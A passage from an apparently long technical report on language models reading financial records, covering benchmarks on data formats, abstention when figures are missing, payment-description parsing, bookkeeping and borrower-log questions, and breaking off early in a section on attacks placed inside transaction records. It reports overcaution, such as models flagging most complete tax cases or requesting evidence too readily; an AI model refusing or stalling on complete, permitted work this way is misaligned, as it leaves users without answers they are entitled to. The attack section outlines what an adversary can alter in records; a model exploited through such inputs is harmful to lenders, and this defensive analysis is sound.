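No format was best for every model and dataset, although all of them presented the same facts. On the Ghanaian data, the highest scores came from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9b-it with GReaT and Llama-3-70B-Instruct with LIFT. On the German data, two models fine-tuned for finance did best with the list and text formats. Using more natural sentences did not reliably improve scores.

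Most models did worse than logistic regression whichever format they received, and with JSON none beat it. Many approved or rejected nearly every applicant. Adding up to eight solved examples to the prompt raised F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6% over prompts without examples, and most of the gain came from the first two. With examples, scores differed only modestly between formats on average. Azime and colleagues compared scores instead of counting changed decisions, so their results don't show how many applicants would have gained or lost a loan because of the format.

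The question in the prompts was whether an applicant was likely to repay, but the Ghanaian data recorded whether the bank had granted the loan. A high score on that data means that a model agreed with past loan officers, whose decisions may have been wrong. In two US applications that Azime and colleagues examined closely, the loan's ID number strongly influenced the models' answers, although it should have no bearing on repayment. Removing such fields before serialization would be an easy precaution.

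Azime and colleagues tested fairness by measuring the gap in approval rates between men and women whose correct outcome was approval. Given records in JSON and no examples, the instruction-trained Gemma-2-27b-it had a gap of 0.17 on the US data. With eight examples, some formats produced gaps above 0.10 on the Ghanaian data. But a program that guessed at random, with no information about sex, had gaps of 0.35 on the US data and 0.38 on the German data. Random variation in such small test sets could therefore account for most of the differences between formats.

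## When the needed information is missing

A model can repair a shifted column because every figure is still in the table. When a figure is missing, the right response depends on why it is missing, which the record often doesn't show.

### What a blank can stand for

Suppose a user gives a model the example statement and asks, "What was spent on energy?" The complete statement gives 94.60. The model might fail to find an amount for one of four reasons.

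| Reason | What happened | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | The account holder made no energy payment in the period | 0.00 from this account |
| Value not recorded | The log lists an energy payment, but the bank's system never stored the amount | The amount is unknown |
| Value lost in extraction | The PDF shows -94.60, but the extractor dropped it | 94.60, from the balances or a second look at the file |
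| Document never uploaded | The user forgot to attach the March statement, or attached another one | No answer until the user supplies the March statement |

The balances help to tell these cases apart. If only the amount cell in the energy row is blank, the amount can be calculated from the balances. If the extractor dropped the whole row, but the bank also prints the closing balance at the top of the page, that balance is 94.60 lower than the one calculated from the remaining rows. The model can then report that 94.60 left the account, but not that it was spent on energy. In a transaction log without balances, a lost energy row looks exactly like a month without an energy payment.

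Scoring software can hide the error of reporting zero for a missing amount. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models on 10,656 receipts and tickets. Many of the 19 fields are legitimately empty, since a restaurant receipt, for example, has no place of departure. Wang and colleagues instructed the model during training to leave missing fields empty, but for amounts of money their scoring program treats 0 and an empty field as the same answer. A model that reports a total of 0.00 when the receipt shows no total therefore gets the same score as one that leaves the total blank. They based the training rewards on this scoring, so training does little to teach a model the difference.

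### FailSafeQA

FailSafeQA, a benchmark that Kamble and colleagues released in February 2025, tests whether a model can answer from imperfect input and whether it abstains when the information it needs is missing. Its 220 questions are about US public companies' annual reports (10-K filings) from 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018, each cut to at most 25,000 tokens. A Llama model wrote the questions and answers. Of the questions, 83% ask for information and the rest ask for a piece of writing, such as a blog post.

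Each question comes in seven versions:

| Version | Change | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Answer |
| Misspelled | Spelling errors in the question | Answer |
| Incomplete | Question cut to search terms | Answer |
| Non-expert | Question reworded without financial terms | Answer |
| OCR errors | Simulated errors in up to 10% of the filing's characters | Answer |
| Missing document | No filing in the prompt | Abstain |
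| Irrelevant document | A filing unrelated to the question | Abstain |

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the responses from 1 to 6, and a grade of 4 or more was a pass. When the document was missing or irrelevant, a response passed only if it declined to answer. A response that acknowledged having no document but then answered from general knowledge got a 3, so the failures include these answers as well as ones invented without that acknowledgment.

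The robustness score R is worst-case accuracy over the five answerable versions. The grounding score G is the average pass rate on the two unanswerable ones:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{missing}} + a_i^{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of questions, and each a is 1 if the model abstains on question i and 0 otherwise. A combined score balances R and G:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RG}{\beta^2 G + R}$$

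The value of β sets the balance. At β = 1 the two count equally, and at lower values G counts for more, until at β = 0 the score is simply G. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best robustness, 0.90, but it failed to abstain in 41% of the unanswerable cases, so its G was 0.59. Palmyra-Fin, a finance model, had an R of 0.83 and a G of 0.80. With β = 1:

$$\text{o3-mini: } \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.59}{0.59 + 0.90} \approx 0.71 \qquad \text{Palmyra-Fin: } \frac{2 \times 0.83 \times 0.80}{0.80 + 0.83} \approx 0.81$$

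Kamble and colleagues used β = 0.5, which favours abstention. The table gives both scores for seven of the 24 models.

| Model | R | Abstained, missing document | Abstained, irrelevant document | G | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
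| o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Palmyra-Fin's first place is somewhat suspect because its maker, the AI company Writer, also built the benchmark. Palmyra-Fin leads with β = 0.5 and Qwen2.5-32B leads with β = 1, but each lead is about 0.01 or less, so the two models are effectively tied. The judge was a Qwen model and may have favoured responses from its own family.

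Kamble and colleagues describe a trade-off between R and G but leave it to later research to establish whether one exists. Their published scores don't show one. Across the 24 models, the two scores correlate at about +0.38, largely because several of the weakest models did badly on both. Among the 17 models with an R of at least 0.80, G ranged from 0.35 to 0.80. A lender who chose a model for its accuracy on damaged reports would learn almost nothing about whether it abstains.

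Simulated OCR errors did less harm than missing documents. They lowered o3-mini's pass rate from 0.98 to 0.90 and that of the small Phi-3-mini from 0.86 to 0.69, but they didn't lower GPT-4o's. All but one of the models abstained less often when the document was missing than when it was irrelevant. Missing documents are easier to prevent than irrelevant ones, since ordinary software can check that a file has arrived before it sends the question to a model. Kamble and colleagues note that software can't detect an irrelevant report in the same way. Bank statements are easier to check than company reports, because a program can compare the account number and dates with the ones it expects.

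Models also made up more information when asked to write text than when asked for information. For o3-mini, G was 0.63 on requests for information and 0.27 on writing tasks. Kamble and colleagues suggest first asking a question to extract the facts, then writing the text. This approach would also suit a lender who wants a credit memo. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

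### Do newer models abstain?

The strongest recent test uses tax cases rather than bank records. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) removed a figure needed for the calculation, such as a person's income, from each of 91 short descriptions of US taxpayers. After a manual check, 78 unanswerable cases remained. The prompt instructed each model to return a number, or "null" if the facts didn't determine the answer.

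In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and owed $6,621 in tax. GPT-5 mini calculated the tax correctly, and it returned null when the text said only that Alice "had income". The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. An answer counts as correct if it was within 10% of the true tax.

| Model | Correct, complete cases | Abstained, figure removed | Abstained, conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
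| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 27.4 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 92.3 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 | 43.2 |

Qwen3.7-Plus was among the most accurate models on complete cases but by far the worst at abstaining. It answered $0 in 47% of the cases with a missing figure. Treating unknown income as zero would produce that answer, but Sadowski and Chudziak saw only the final answers and can't confirm the cause. A system that accepted the $0 would record that the taxpayer owed nothing.

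Claude Sonnet 4.6's 85% partly reflects general caution, since it also abstained on 16.5% of the complete cases. The answer format may explain why its accuracy, like GPT-5.2's, was low: neither model reasoned step by step by default, and answering with a single number left no room for intermediate steps.

The models caught far more missing figures when asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, but they flagged too many complete cases to be useful. They labelled 95% to 100% of the cases with a removed figure as missing information, along with 80% of the complete cases on average. If 100 of 1,000 records were incomplete, a checker with those rates would flag about 820, and only about 12% of the flags would be right. Some of the flags on complete cases are defensible, because the descriptions leave out details such as age that a strict reader might require.

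The same check worked much better on contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak added a conflicting fact to some cases, such as a statement that a couple filed jointly when the text also had them filing separately. The four most accurate models ignored the conflict and gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, they reported a contradiction in 75% to 83% of these cases. Overriding the calculation whenever the check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on complete cases by at most 5.1 points. A missing fact may stop a calculation, whereas either of two conflicting facts lets it continue, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

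### Asking for the missing document

When a reviewer abstains, somebody still has to obtain the missing evidence. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 104 completed risk reviews from a company's Chinese-language records. At each of 680 points, a model received only what the human reviewer had seen by then, and either proceeded or requested one more piece of evidence. The reviewer had requested evidence at 583 of these points and proceeded at 97.

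A request earned credit if it matched a gap that experts had confirmed with later evidence. Ling-2.6-1T, the best model, made requests at 96.57% of the points where the reviewer had made one. Of those requests, 82.58% earned credit, so it succeeded at about 80% of the points. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at 75.98%. Qwen3.7-Max's requests earned credit more often (87.67%), but it made them at only 57.80% of the points, so its overall success rate was 50.68%.

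Most of the models asked for more information too readily. Zhong and colleagues compared how often each of 32 model configurations agreed with the reviewer's decisions to ask and to proceed. Agreement was higher on decisions to ask, by a median of 46 percentage points. A program that always asked would match 86% of the reviewer's decisions but never approve anything. However, the records show only what one reviewer did, and a model that asked for more may sometimes have been right.

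A missing document can look like a breach of the rules, as a small trial at Austria's Erste Bank shows. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 check 11 real corporate loan applications against 36 lending rules. The model could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "missing information", and it answered "missing information" in 25 of the 396 checks. Most of those 25 checks concerned rules that refer to other documents, which the system couldn't open.

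In another application, the model marked a rule as non-compliant because a required analysis of industry risk was absent. Voboril counts this as a correct finding, since the files given to the model didn't include everything the rule required. But readers can't tell from the verdict whether the account manager never wrote the analysis or the system never received it, so "missing information" would have been the safer label. Voboril did not score every check, so the trial gives no error rate for either verdict.

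Other tests are weaker evidence about financial records. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed an essential assumption, such as the accounting standard, from 842 exam-style finance questions. They conclude that general models tend to guess and that most finance-specialized models fail to identify what is missing. They also report that accuracy consistently fell, but three of the five reasoning models they tested scored higher on the incomplete questions. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the Chinese questions rose from 10.53% to 84.57%. A jump that large suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring.

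JurisTech (2026), a firm that sells lending software, gave eight models a test of 45 multiple-choice questions. Only 15 were about finance, and none of those had a correct option. In one, the models were asked for the return on equity of a food stall that "makes $3,200 a month" after an investment of $15,000, with three brothers sharing the business. The main gap in the question is that "makes" could mean sales or profit. If it means profit, the annual return is 256%. JurisTech points to the missing shareholding percentage, but the stall's own return doesn't depend on how the brothers split ownership.

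JurisTech ran the test once with the instruction "Answer questions" and once with an instruction to answer "truthfully and honestly". The second wording raised GPT-5.4's rating from Fair to Very Good and Claude Opus 4.7's from Bad to Fair, but it lowered the ratings of GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1. Other language models assigned these ratings, and JurisTech hasn't published the full set of questions. The test used too few questions to rank the models, but the mixed results are a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

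### When a failed extraction becomes a zero

Even when a model handles a record correctly, the software that stores its output may turn a missing value into a false zero. Suppose a lender extracts the salary from six monthly statements, each showing 2,450.00, and one extraction fails. If the software stores the failure as zero, average monthly income drops to 2,041.67. With overdraft fees instead of salary, the same mistake would make the borrower look safer.

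*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) examined a similar problem in research on company filings. Four models read the risk sections of US annual reports and returned three lists: the risks, the economic shocks that had affected the company, and the shocks it expected. Every item needed a supporting quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the filing. If any quotation failed this check, the program rejected all three lists.

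One model identified a past shock at the chipmaker Skyworks Solutions and supported it with a valid quotation. But four of its 32 quotations about other risks ran across bullet points and failed the check, so the program discarded the shock too. A researcher who then entered zero would record that Skyworks had reported no shock. Models had seldom made up the quotations that failed, and most of these differed from the filing only in formatting or small omissions.

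Gun expresses the error from false zeros as a sum:

$$\theta = d + (1-r)p$$

The share of filings in which the model's output would contain a shock if every output were usable is θ, and d is the share the researcher finds after counting failures as zeros. If r is the acceptance rate and p is the share of failed outputs that would have contained a shock, then θ = d + (1 − r)p. The last term can't be negative, so counting failures as zeros can understate the true share but never overstate it. For example, if 90 of 100 outputs pass, 72 of them contain a shock, and 8 of the 10 failures would have contained one, the researcher reports 72% when the right figure is 80%.

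Leaving out the failures avoids false zeros but can still bias the result, because some filings fail more often than others. Each model failed on less than 12% of the 12,398 risk sections, but different models failed on different sections, so only 77.6% had usable results from all four. Excluding placeholder sections with almost no text, that share was 48% for filings from 2000 and 85% for those from 2025.

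That pattern could create a false trend. If 84% of each year's sections contained a shock, a researcher who needed all four models and counted each failure as zero would measure a rise from about 40% in 2000 to 71% in 2025.

Accepting each list separately raised the usable share from 77.6% to 98.6%, because a bad quotation about risks no longer deleted a good one about shocks. The share of 2009 filings in which at least one model found a shock rose from 79.5% to 83.5%. Across all the years, Gun found much smaller effects on statistical relationships, with estimates generally moving by about a percentage point or less. How much a lost extraction matters therefore depends on whether the researcher is measuring a level, a trend or a relationship.

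Cleaning rules can create zeros too. One of Gun's rules deleted any shock that began after the year of the filing, which emptied some lists that had passed every check. A separate model classified only about 6% of the deleted records as valid, so most of the deletions were justified. But without a log, an emptied list would look like an ordinary zero in the database. Gun recommends logging such deletions and storing a failed extraction as missing, never as zero. A lender could do the same by storing a status beside each amount, such as "read from statement", "extraction failed" or "statement not received".

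Several models can agree that information is missing from a filing when it is there. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, a companion study of debt agreements, Gun (2026) had four models look for covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as a maximum level of debt. About one in twenty filings that all four models marked as having no covenant threshold did state one. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the models shared, including which part of the filing they received. Adding a fifth model would not help if the threshold was missing from the text they all received. Gun found the misses by having separate models read the filings in full.

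## Short payment descriptions and long transaction logs

Even a complete, undamaged bank statement can be hard to read, because many payment descriptions are cryptic from the start. The shop, its card payment processor and the bank may each add or cut text, and the result has to fit in a short field.

Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, studied 8,015 descriptions from Mastercard transaction data. The descriptions ranged from 7 to 86 characters, with a median of 34. One example, "VIATOR IT-1558003355 360 3RD ST, STE 400, SAN FRANCISCO 7027495744", runs together a company name, a reference, an address and a phone number. Descriptions from business accounts are no tidier. Aluffi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation*, give the example "UTILTY ENERG PAY MAR2024 9876 FT", in which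 "utility" and "energy" are each missing a letter.

### One description, piece by piece

The example statement has a milder case, "SQ *GREENLEAF 0417".

| Piece | Likely meaning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| SQ * | Square, a company that processes card payments for shops | What the shop sells |
| GREENLEAF | The shop's name | Whether the name is complete or cut from something like "Greenleaf Garden Centre" |
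| 0417 | A store number or a payment reference | Which of the two it is |

The last piece matters under Huang and colleagues' rules for labelling descriptions, which split "SQ* WAL-MART #1234" into a payment intermediary, "SQ*", and a merchant, "WAL-MART #1234". Store numbers stay with the merchant's name, but order numbers and other references go into a separate field. A single payment doesn't show where 0417 belongs. It is probably a store number if the next payment to Greenleaf also ends in 0417, and probably a reference if the digits change.

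### Finding the merchant

Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Mastercard, tested how small a model could be and still reliably split payment descriptions into fields. Human experts filled in ten fields for each description, including merchant, reference, street and phone number. The researchers fine-tuned models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,125 of the descriptions and compared them on 1,213 others. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

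| Model | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after | All ten fields right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | 96.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 75.8 | 96.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 27.1 | 94.6 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.7 | 93.9 | 85.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.0 | 87.4 | 73.1 |

Some of the low scores before fine-tuning reflect formatting failures. The smallest Gemma model, for example, scored zero because the scoring program could not read any of its output.

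After fine-tuning, a model half the size of Llama did about as well, but even the best models in the table made at least one mistake in about one in twelve descriptions. The mistakes were concentrated in the open-ended fields. Mastercard's existing 8-billion-parameter system scored 99.6% on US states, which come from a short list of two-letter codes, but 95.4% on merchant names and 94.8% on references. The smallest Gemma model scored 98.3% on states but only about 83% on names and references, the two fields that 0417 could belong to.

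The dataset contained 6,411 different merchant names, so many of those in the test were probably new to the models. Huang and colleagues did not score familiar and unfamiliar merchants separately, so it is unknown how much unfamiliar names lowered the scores. The scores are also slightly inflated, because they saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the test descriptions.

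Moving a model to a different computing service can also change its accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran 14 of the fine-tuned models on a commercial platform, the Gemma and Qwen models lost at most 1.1 points, while the two versions of Aya lost 2.7 and 5.1 points. The researchers didn't identify the cause of Aya's losses.

### Deciding what a payment was for

Lenders need categories as well as names, because a loan repayment and a supplier payment mean different things for a borrower's finances. Aluffi and colleagues worked with a UK lender on transactions from nine small manufacturers. Experts at the lender categorized the payments of three firms by hand. The payments of two of these firms were used for training, and those of the third for testing.

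Some categories had very few training examples, with only 27 rent payments compared with 565 supplier payments. To add more, the researchers had GPT-4o write variations on real descriptions. For example, it turned "biffa waste servic ltd b47391 bbp" into "veolia refuse service payment ref ltd vrs b47392", which keeps the purpose but names another waste company. For rent, they added 30 synthetic descriptions for each real one.

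A cleaning program then removed punctuation, reference numbers and common filler words, and grouped descriptions that meant the same thing. "PYMT inv 24534 AMZN" and "PYMT inv 234325 AMAZON" both became "amazon payment". Similar cleaning would reduce the Greenleaf description to little more than the shop's name, so nobody would have to interpret 0417, but a possible store number would be lost.

The researchers fine-tuned FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, on the cleaned synthetic descriptions. It chose the right category for 73.5% of the test firm's payments. When its confidence was above 0.8, it was right 90.4% of the time, so a lender could accept those answers and send the rest to a person. GPT-4o, given guidelines but no past transactions, scored 60.4% in a single run.

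Part of FinBERT's score came from a final adjustment, which raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.4% in a comparison of methods. The model gives each category a raw score z, and the adjustment changes it to:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z}{T} + b$$

Dividing every score by the same positive number T can't change which category scores highest. The extra correct answers must therefore come from b, which makes some categories more likely and others less likely for every payment. The researchers set b using the mix of payments at real firms. This helps with a firm that has a similar mix, but it could lead to wrong categories for a firm with an unusual one.

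The mix of categories also makes accuracy figures easy to misread. Supplier payments made up 40.55% of one test sample, so a program that always answered "suppliers" would have scored about 41%. A version of FinBERT that the researchers fine-tuned from scratch for comparison scored 40.6%, and it may have done little more than give that same answer every time.

The study is weak evidence about unfamiliar businesses because its main accuracy figure comes from one firm in the same sector as the training firms. Experts also categorized 100 payments from each of six other manufacturers, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on those payments.

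A user's transaction history makes repeated payments easier to categorize. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) describes a method that finds a user's most similar past transactions and copies their category. Used alone, this method was right 65.8% of the time. Adding a model that looks for wider patterns raised this to 68.7%, and the right category was among the system's first five suggestions 88.0% of the time. The added model did better than the copying method when nothing in the user's history was a close match.

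General-purpose models have improved since then. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports a test by Digits, an accounting-software company, in which none of 19 leading models scored above 70% on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* describes a later test of 2,000 transactions from four businesses, in which the best model scored 81%. With tools and extra instructions it reached 87%, though such set-ups ran 5 to 22 times slower. Five models beat the outsourced accountants in the same test.

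The two samples differ, so the rise doesn't measure progress alone. Digits also sells a competing product, which it scored at 97.8%. Even a model that recognized every merchant would make some errors, because the same Uber charge may be staff travel on one account and a cost of serving customers on another, and the description alone doesn't show which.

### From rows to whole logs

A small error rate per row becomes a large one per log. If a model reads each row correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all n rows correctly is:

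$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

At 99.5% accuracy, a 400-row statement will contain two errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is:

$$0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$$

| Accuracy per row | 40 rows all correct | 400 rows all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66.9% | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| 99.9% | 96.1% | 67.0% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

To get 95% of 400-row statements entirely right, a model could afford only about one error in every 7,800 rows.

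The result changes if errors cluster, as they do on visually complex pages. Suppose the 400 rows fill 20 pages, and the model gets either every row on a page right or all 20 wrong. If it fails on 0.5% of pages, its accuracy per row is still 99.5%, but 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, of statements are entirely correct. A lender who knows only the accuracy per row can't tell whether the errors are spread across many statements or concentrated in a few.

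A model can also repeat the same error throughout a log. If it mistakes Greenleaf for a restaurant once, it will probably do so every time. If the account holder spends 18.50 there each week, the model will overstate a year's restaurant spending by 962.00. These errors all raise the total, whereas random errors would partly cancel out because the model would wrongly include some payments and wrongly exclude others.

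Mistakes do the most damage when later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose a log has no balance column and a model works out the balances. If it reads the energy payment as 84.60 instead of 94.60, every later balance will be 10.00 too high. One error at a random point in a 400-row log would make about 200 balances wrong on average, even if the model read every other row correctly.

### A year of bookkeeping

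AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose released in 2025, measured this kind of build-up in the accounts of a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books month after month over a year of financial data, which meant recording each month's transactions and checking that the accounts agreed with outside records such as bank statements. The benchmark compared their results with a certified accountant's figures.

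According to Public Accountant, the strongest models did reasonably well at first, with balances usually within 1% of the accountant's after one month. By the end, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models put some transactions in the wrong category. They also recorded some before correctly interpreting the source data, then had trouble undoing the mistake. Once the accounts contained errors, the models' output became confused and they stopped trying to correct the errors, which led to more.

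Penrose used genuine records and did not damage them, so the models themselves made the errors that later misled them. The test covered only one company and used 2025 models, which are now well behind the best. It seems that no one has rerun it with 2026 models.

*PersonaLedger* (Yuan, Farnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift when a Llama model invented transaction logs instead of reading real ones. The logs showed groceries bought too often, subscriptions dropped after one month and a bill overpaid because the model had miscalculated the balance. The errors accumulated as the log grew. The researchers therefore gave the arithmetic to an ordinary program, which keeps the balances, checks each day's proposed transactions against accounting rules and sends faulty ones back to the model with an explanation. A bookkeeping system could divide the work the same way, though the researchers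 tested this only for generating data.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to AccountingBench, sets 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of one month. Unlike in AccountingBench, an early mistake can't carry over into the next month, though it can still spoil the rest of a task. The tasks include matching accounts against each other, posting transactions and explaining differences from a budget. Accounting experts wrote a checklist for each task, with about 14 points on average.

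Claude Fable 5 met the most checklist points, 56.4%. When each model tried every task eight times, however, none got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model succeeded on any attempt. Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose worlds in which three leading models scored poorly, so these figures overstate how often a model would fail at ordinary bookkeeping.

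The best models usually found the right documents but made mistakes afterwards. In 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models, reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model, and no model failed because it misused a software tool. In seven cases, a model worked out a correct intermediate figure and then dropped or contradicted it.

One task shows how accounts can agree and still be wrong. A law firm had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys on a client's case and recorded it as an ordinary expense, although it should have been an advance for the client to repay. Two records of client advances both showed $0.00 because the payment was missing from both. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, compared them and concluded from the match that no adjustment was needed.

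Scores have risen quickly. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the benchmark's current leaderboard, lists a top score of 71.5%, though this isn't directly comparable with the earlier result because the benchmark now has 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor, which runs the benchmark, still concludes that models can't reliably close the books.

Language models already do better than people on shorter and clearer tasks. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes.

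*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) describes a small trial with real records. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 entered a UK firm's 59 transactions for one quarter and prepared its tax return, and the net value-added tax was off by only 7 pence. The model had the receipts and notes on anything the records alone didn't explain, which a lender reading a stranger's statement would lack. Larger errors can also cancel in a net figure, so the small difference doesn't show that every row was correct.

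### Questions about borrowers' logs

A lender usually reads a transaction log to draw conclusions about the borrower. *CCLUPE* (2026) tests models on this task with 4,062 questions about the accounts of individuals and small businesses in China, such as whether income is regular, whether spending depends on a few merchants and whether the borrower is running short of cash. The questions leave out amounts and dates, so a model has to find the relevant rows itself. The hardest questions take at least five steps.

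The benchmark's logs are synthetic, although it describes them as authentic. Its published instructions told a language model to study real bank records and write new logs of 50 to 300 transactions with similar patterns.

Some questions have several right options, and the scoring penalizes a model for choosing wrong ones. If G is the set of right options and M the set the model chose, the score for a question is:

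$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{|G \cap M|}{|G|} - \lambda\,\frac{|M \setminus G|}{|M|}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of right options that the model chose, and the second is the share of its choices that were wrong. The penalty λ is greater than 1, but the paper doesn't give its value. If λ were 1.5 and two of four options were right, a model that chose only one right option would score 0.5. Choosing both right options and one wrong one would also score 0.5, and choosing all four would score 0.25.

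A second measure, the Log-Score, penalizes misreadings again by multiplying the overall score by (1 − m)², where m is the average share of wrong choices. A model with a score of 44 and 30% wrong choices would have a Log-Score of about 22.

| Model | One right option | Several right options | Calculation | Average | Log-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 52.0 | 17.7 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
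| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 51.8 | 13.9 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 24.8 | 91.0 | 34.2 | 39.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5 | 39.3 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 22.8 | 82.2 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.6 | 66.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 1.5 |

Reasoning helped, but the scores in the first two columns are strange. Qwen 3 Max and Gemini 3 did very well when several options were right and poorly when only one was, while the two reasoning models did the reverse. Differences in how well the models understood the logs don't readily explain this split. Some models may have habitually chosen several options and others only one, in which case the scores partly measure answering style. The paper's discussion treats these columns as single-turn and multi-turn conversations and reports that every model did worse on the second, which the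 table contradicts.

GPT-5 with reasoning scored 62.5 on questions about sudden spikes in spending and 46.6 on questions about how concentrated the spending was. A spike may show up in a single row, whereas measuring concentration requires adding up the spending at each merchant across the whole log. But the gap could be due to chance, because nearly all the spike scores are multiples of 6.25, which suggests there were only 16 spike questions.

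### Damaging a log on purpose

Every log in *CCLUPE* is clean. The instructions for writing them banned blank cells and required the balances to add up, and a program then removed any log with a contradiction. Credit specialists who advised on the benchmark said that real applications often have incomplete or inconsistent documents. The paper acknowledges that accuracy may fall on noisy or malformed logs and leaves that test to future work.

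Few published tests use deliberately damaged bank transaction logs. Most evidence about blank cells, shifted columns and misread digits comes from company accounts and general tables, and it is unclear how well it applies to transaction logs with hundreds of short rows and cryptic descriptions.

*FinBalance* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It requires a model to turn each invented bundle of accounting documents into a list of accounting entries and a final balance sheet. In 230 cases, the documents contain a planted contradiction of one of 23 kinds, such as an invoice total that doesn't match its lines or conflicting closing balances. In the example statement, the summary could give a closing balance of 2,463.92 while the table ends at 2,436.92. An answer counts as correct only if it reports the contradiction and identifies its kind. These changes are therefore not answer-preserving,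 because the correct response is to report the conflict instead of producing a balance sheet.

*FinBalance* also separates reading errors from arithmetic errors. A program replays the model's entries from the opening balance and checks whether they produce the correct balance sheet. If they do but the model's balance sheet is wrong, the model read the documents correctly but made an arithmetic error, which is easier to fix with software than a reading error.

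Yuan and colleagues have published a dataset that could be used for a proper test of damaged logs. It contains 30 million synthetic transactions from about 23,000 users, and the program that generated them checked the underlying balances as it ran. A tester could blank, shift or alter rows and still know the right answers. The descriptions would first have to be made messier, because the merchants have tidy names such as "Walmart" and "Netflix". The logs also have no balance column, so the tester would have to add one to find out whether models use it to recover a damaged amount.

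## Attacks placed inside transaction records

An attacker can choose the most harmful change to a record, but only from changes to the parts they can alter. A test that ignores this limit can make a model look far weaker or far safer than it is.

### What an attacker can change

In the example statement, the person who sent 0.02 on 7 March chose the amount and could write the reference text. They couldn't change any other row, and the bank calculated the new balance. A borrower who owns the account can add transactions by spending money or asking a friend to send some, and can write whatever they like in a loan application. Someone who edits a PDF copy can change every figure, but a lender who gets the records directly from the bank never reads that copy.

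| Part of the record | Stranger who sends a payment | Borrower who uses the account | Borrower who edits a PDF copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | In that payment | In new payments | Anywhere |
| Amount | In that payment, at its cost | In new payments, at their cost | Anywhere |
| Past transactions | No | No | Yes |
| Running balance | Only by the amount sent | Only by the amounts of new payments | Yes, but the later balances must still add up |

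*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits matter by attacking models that predict fraud or loan default from tables of numbers and categories. None was a language model. The main attack moved each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, in whichever direction most damaged the prediction. Zeng and colleagues then counted the altered records that changed a prediction and still obeyed the rules for a valid record.

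One rule for loans says that the monthly instalment must follow from the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

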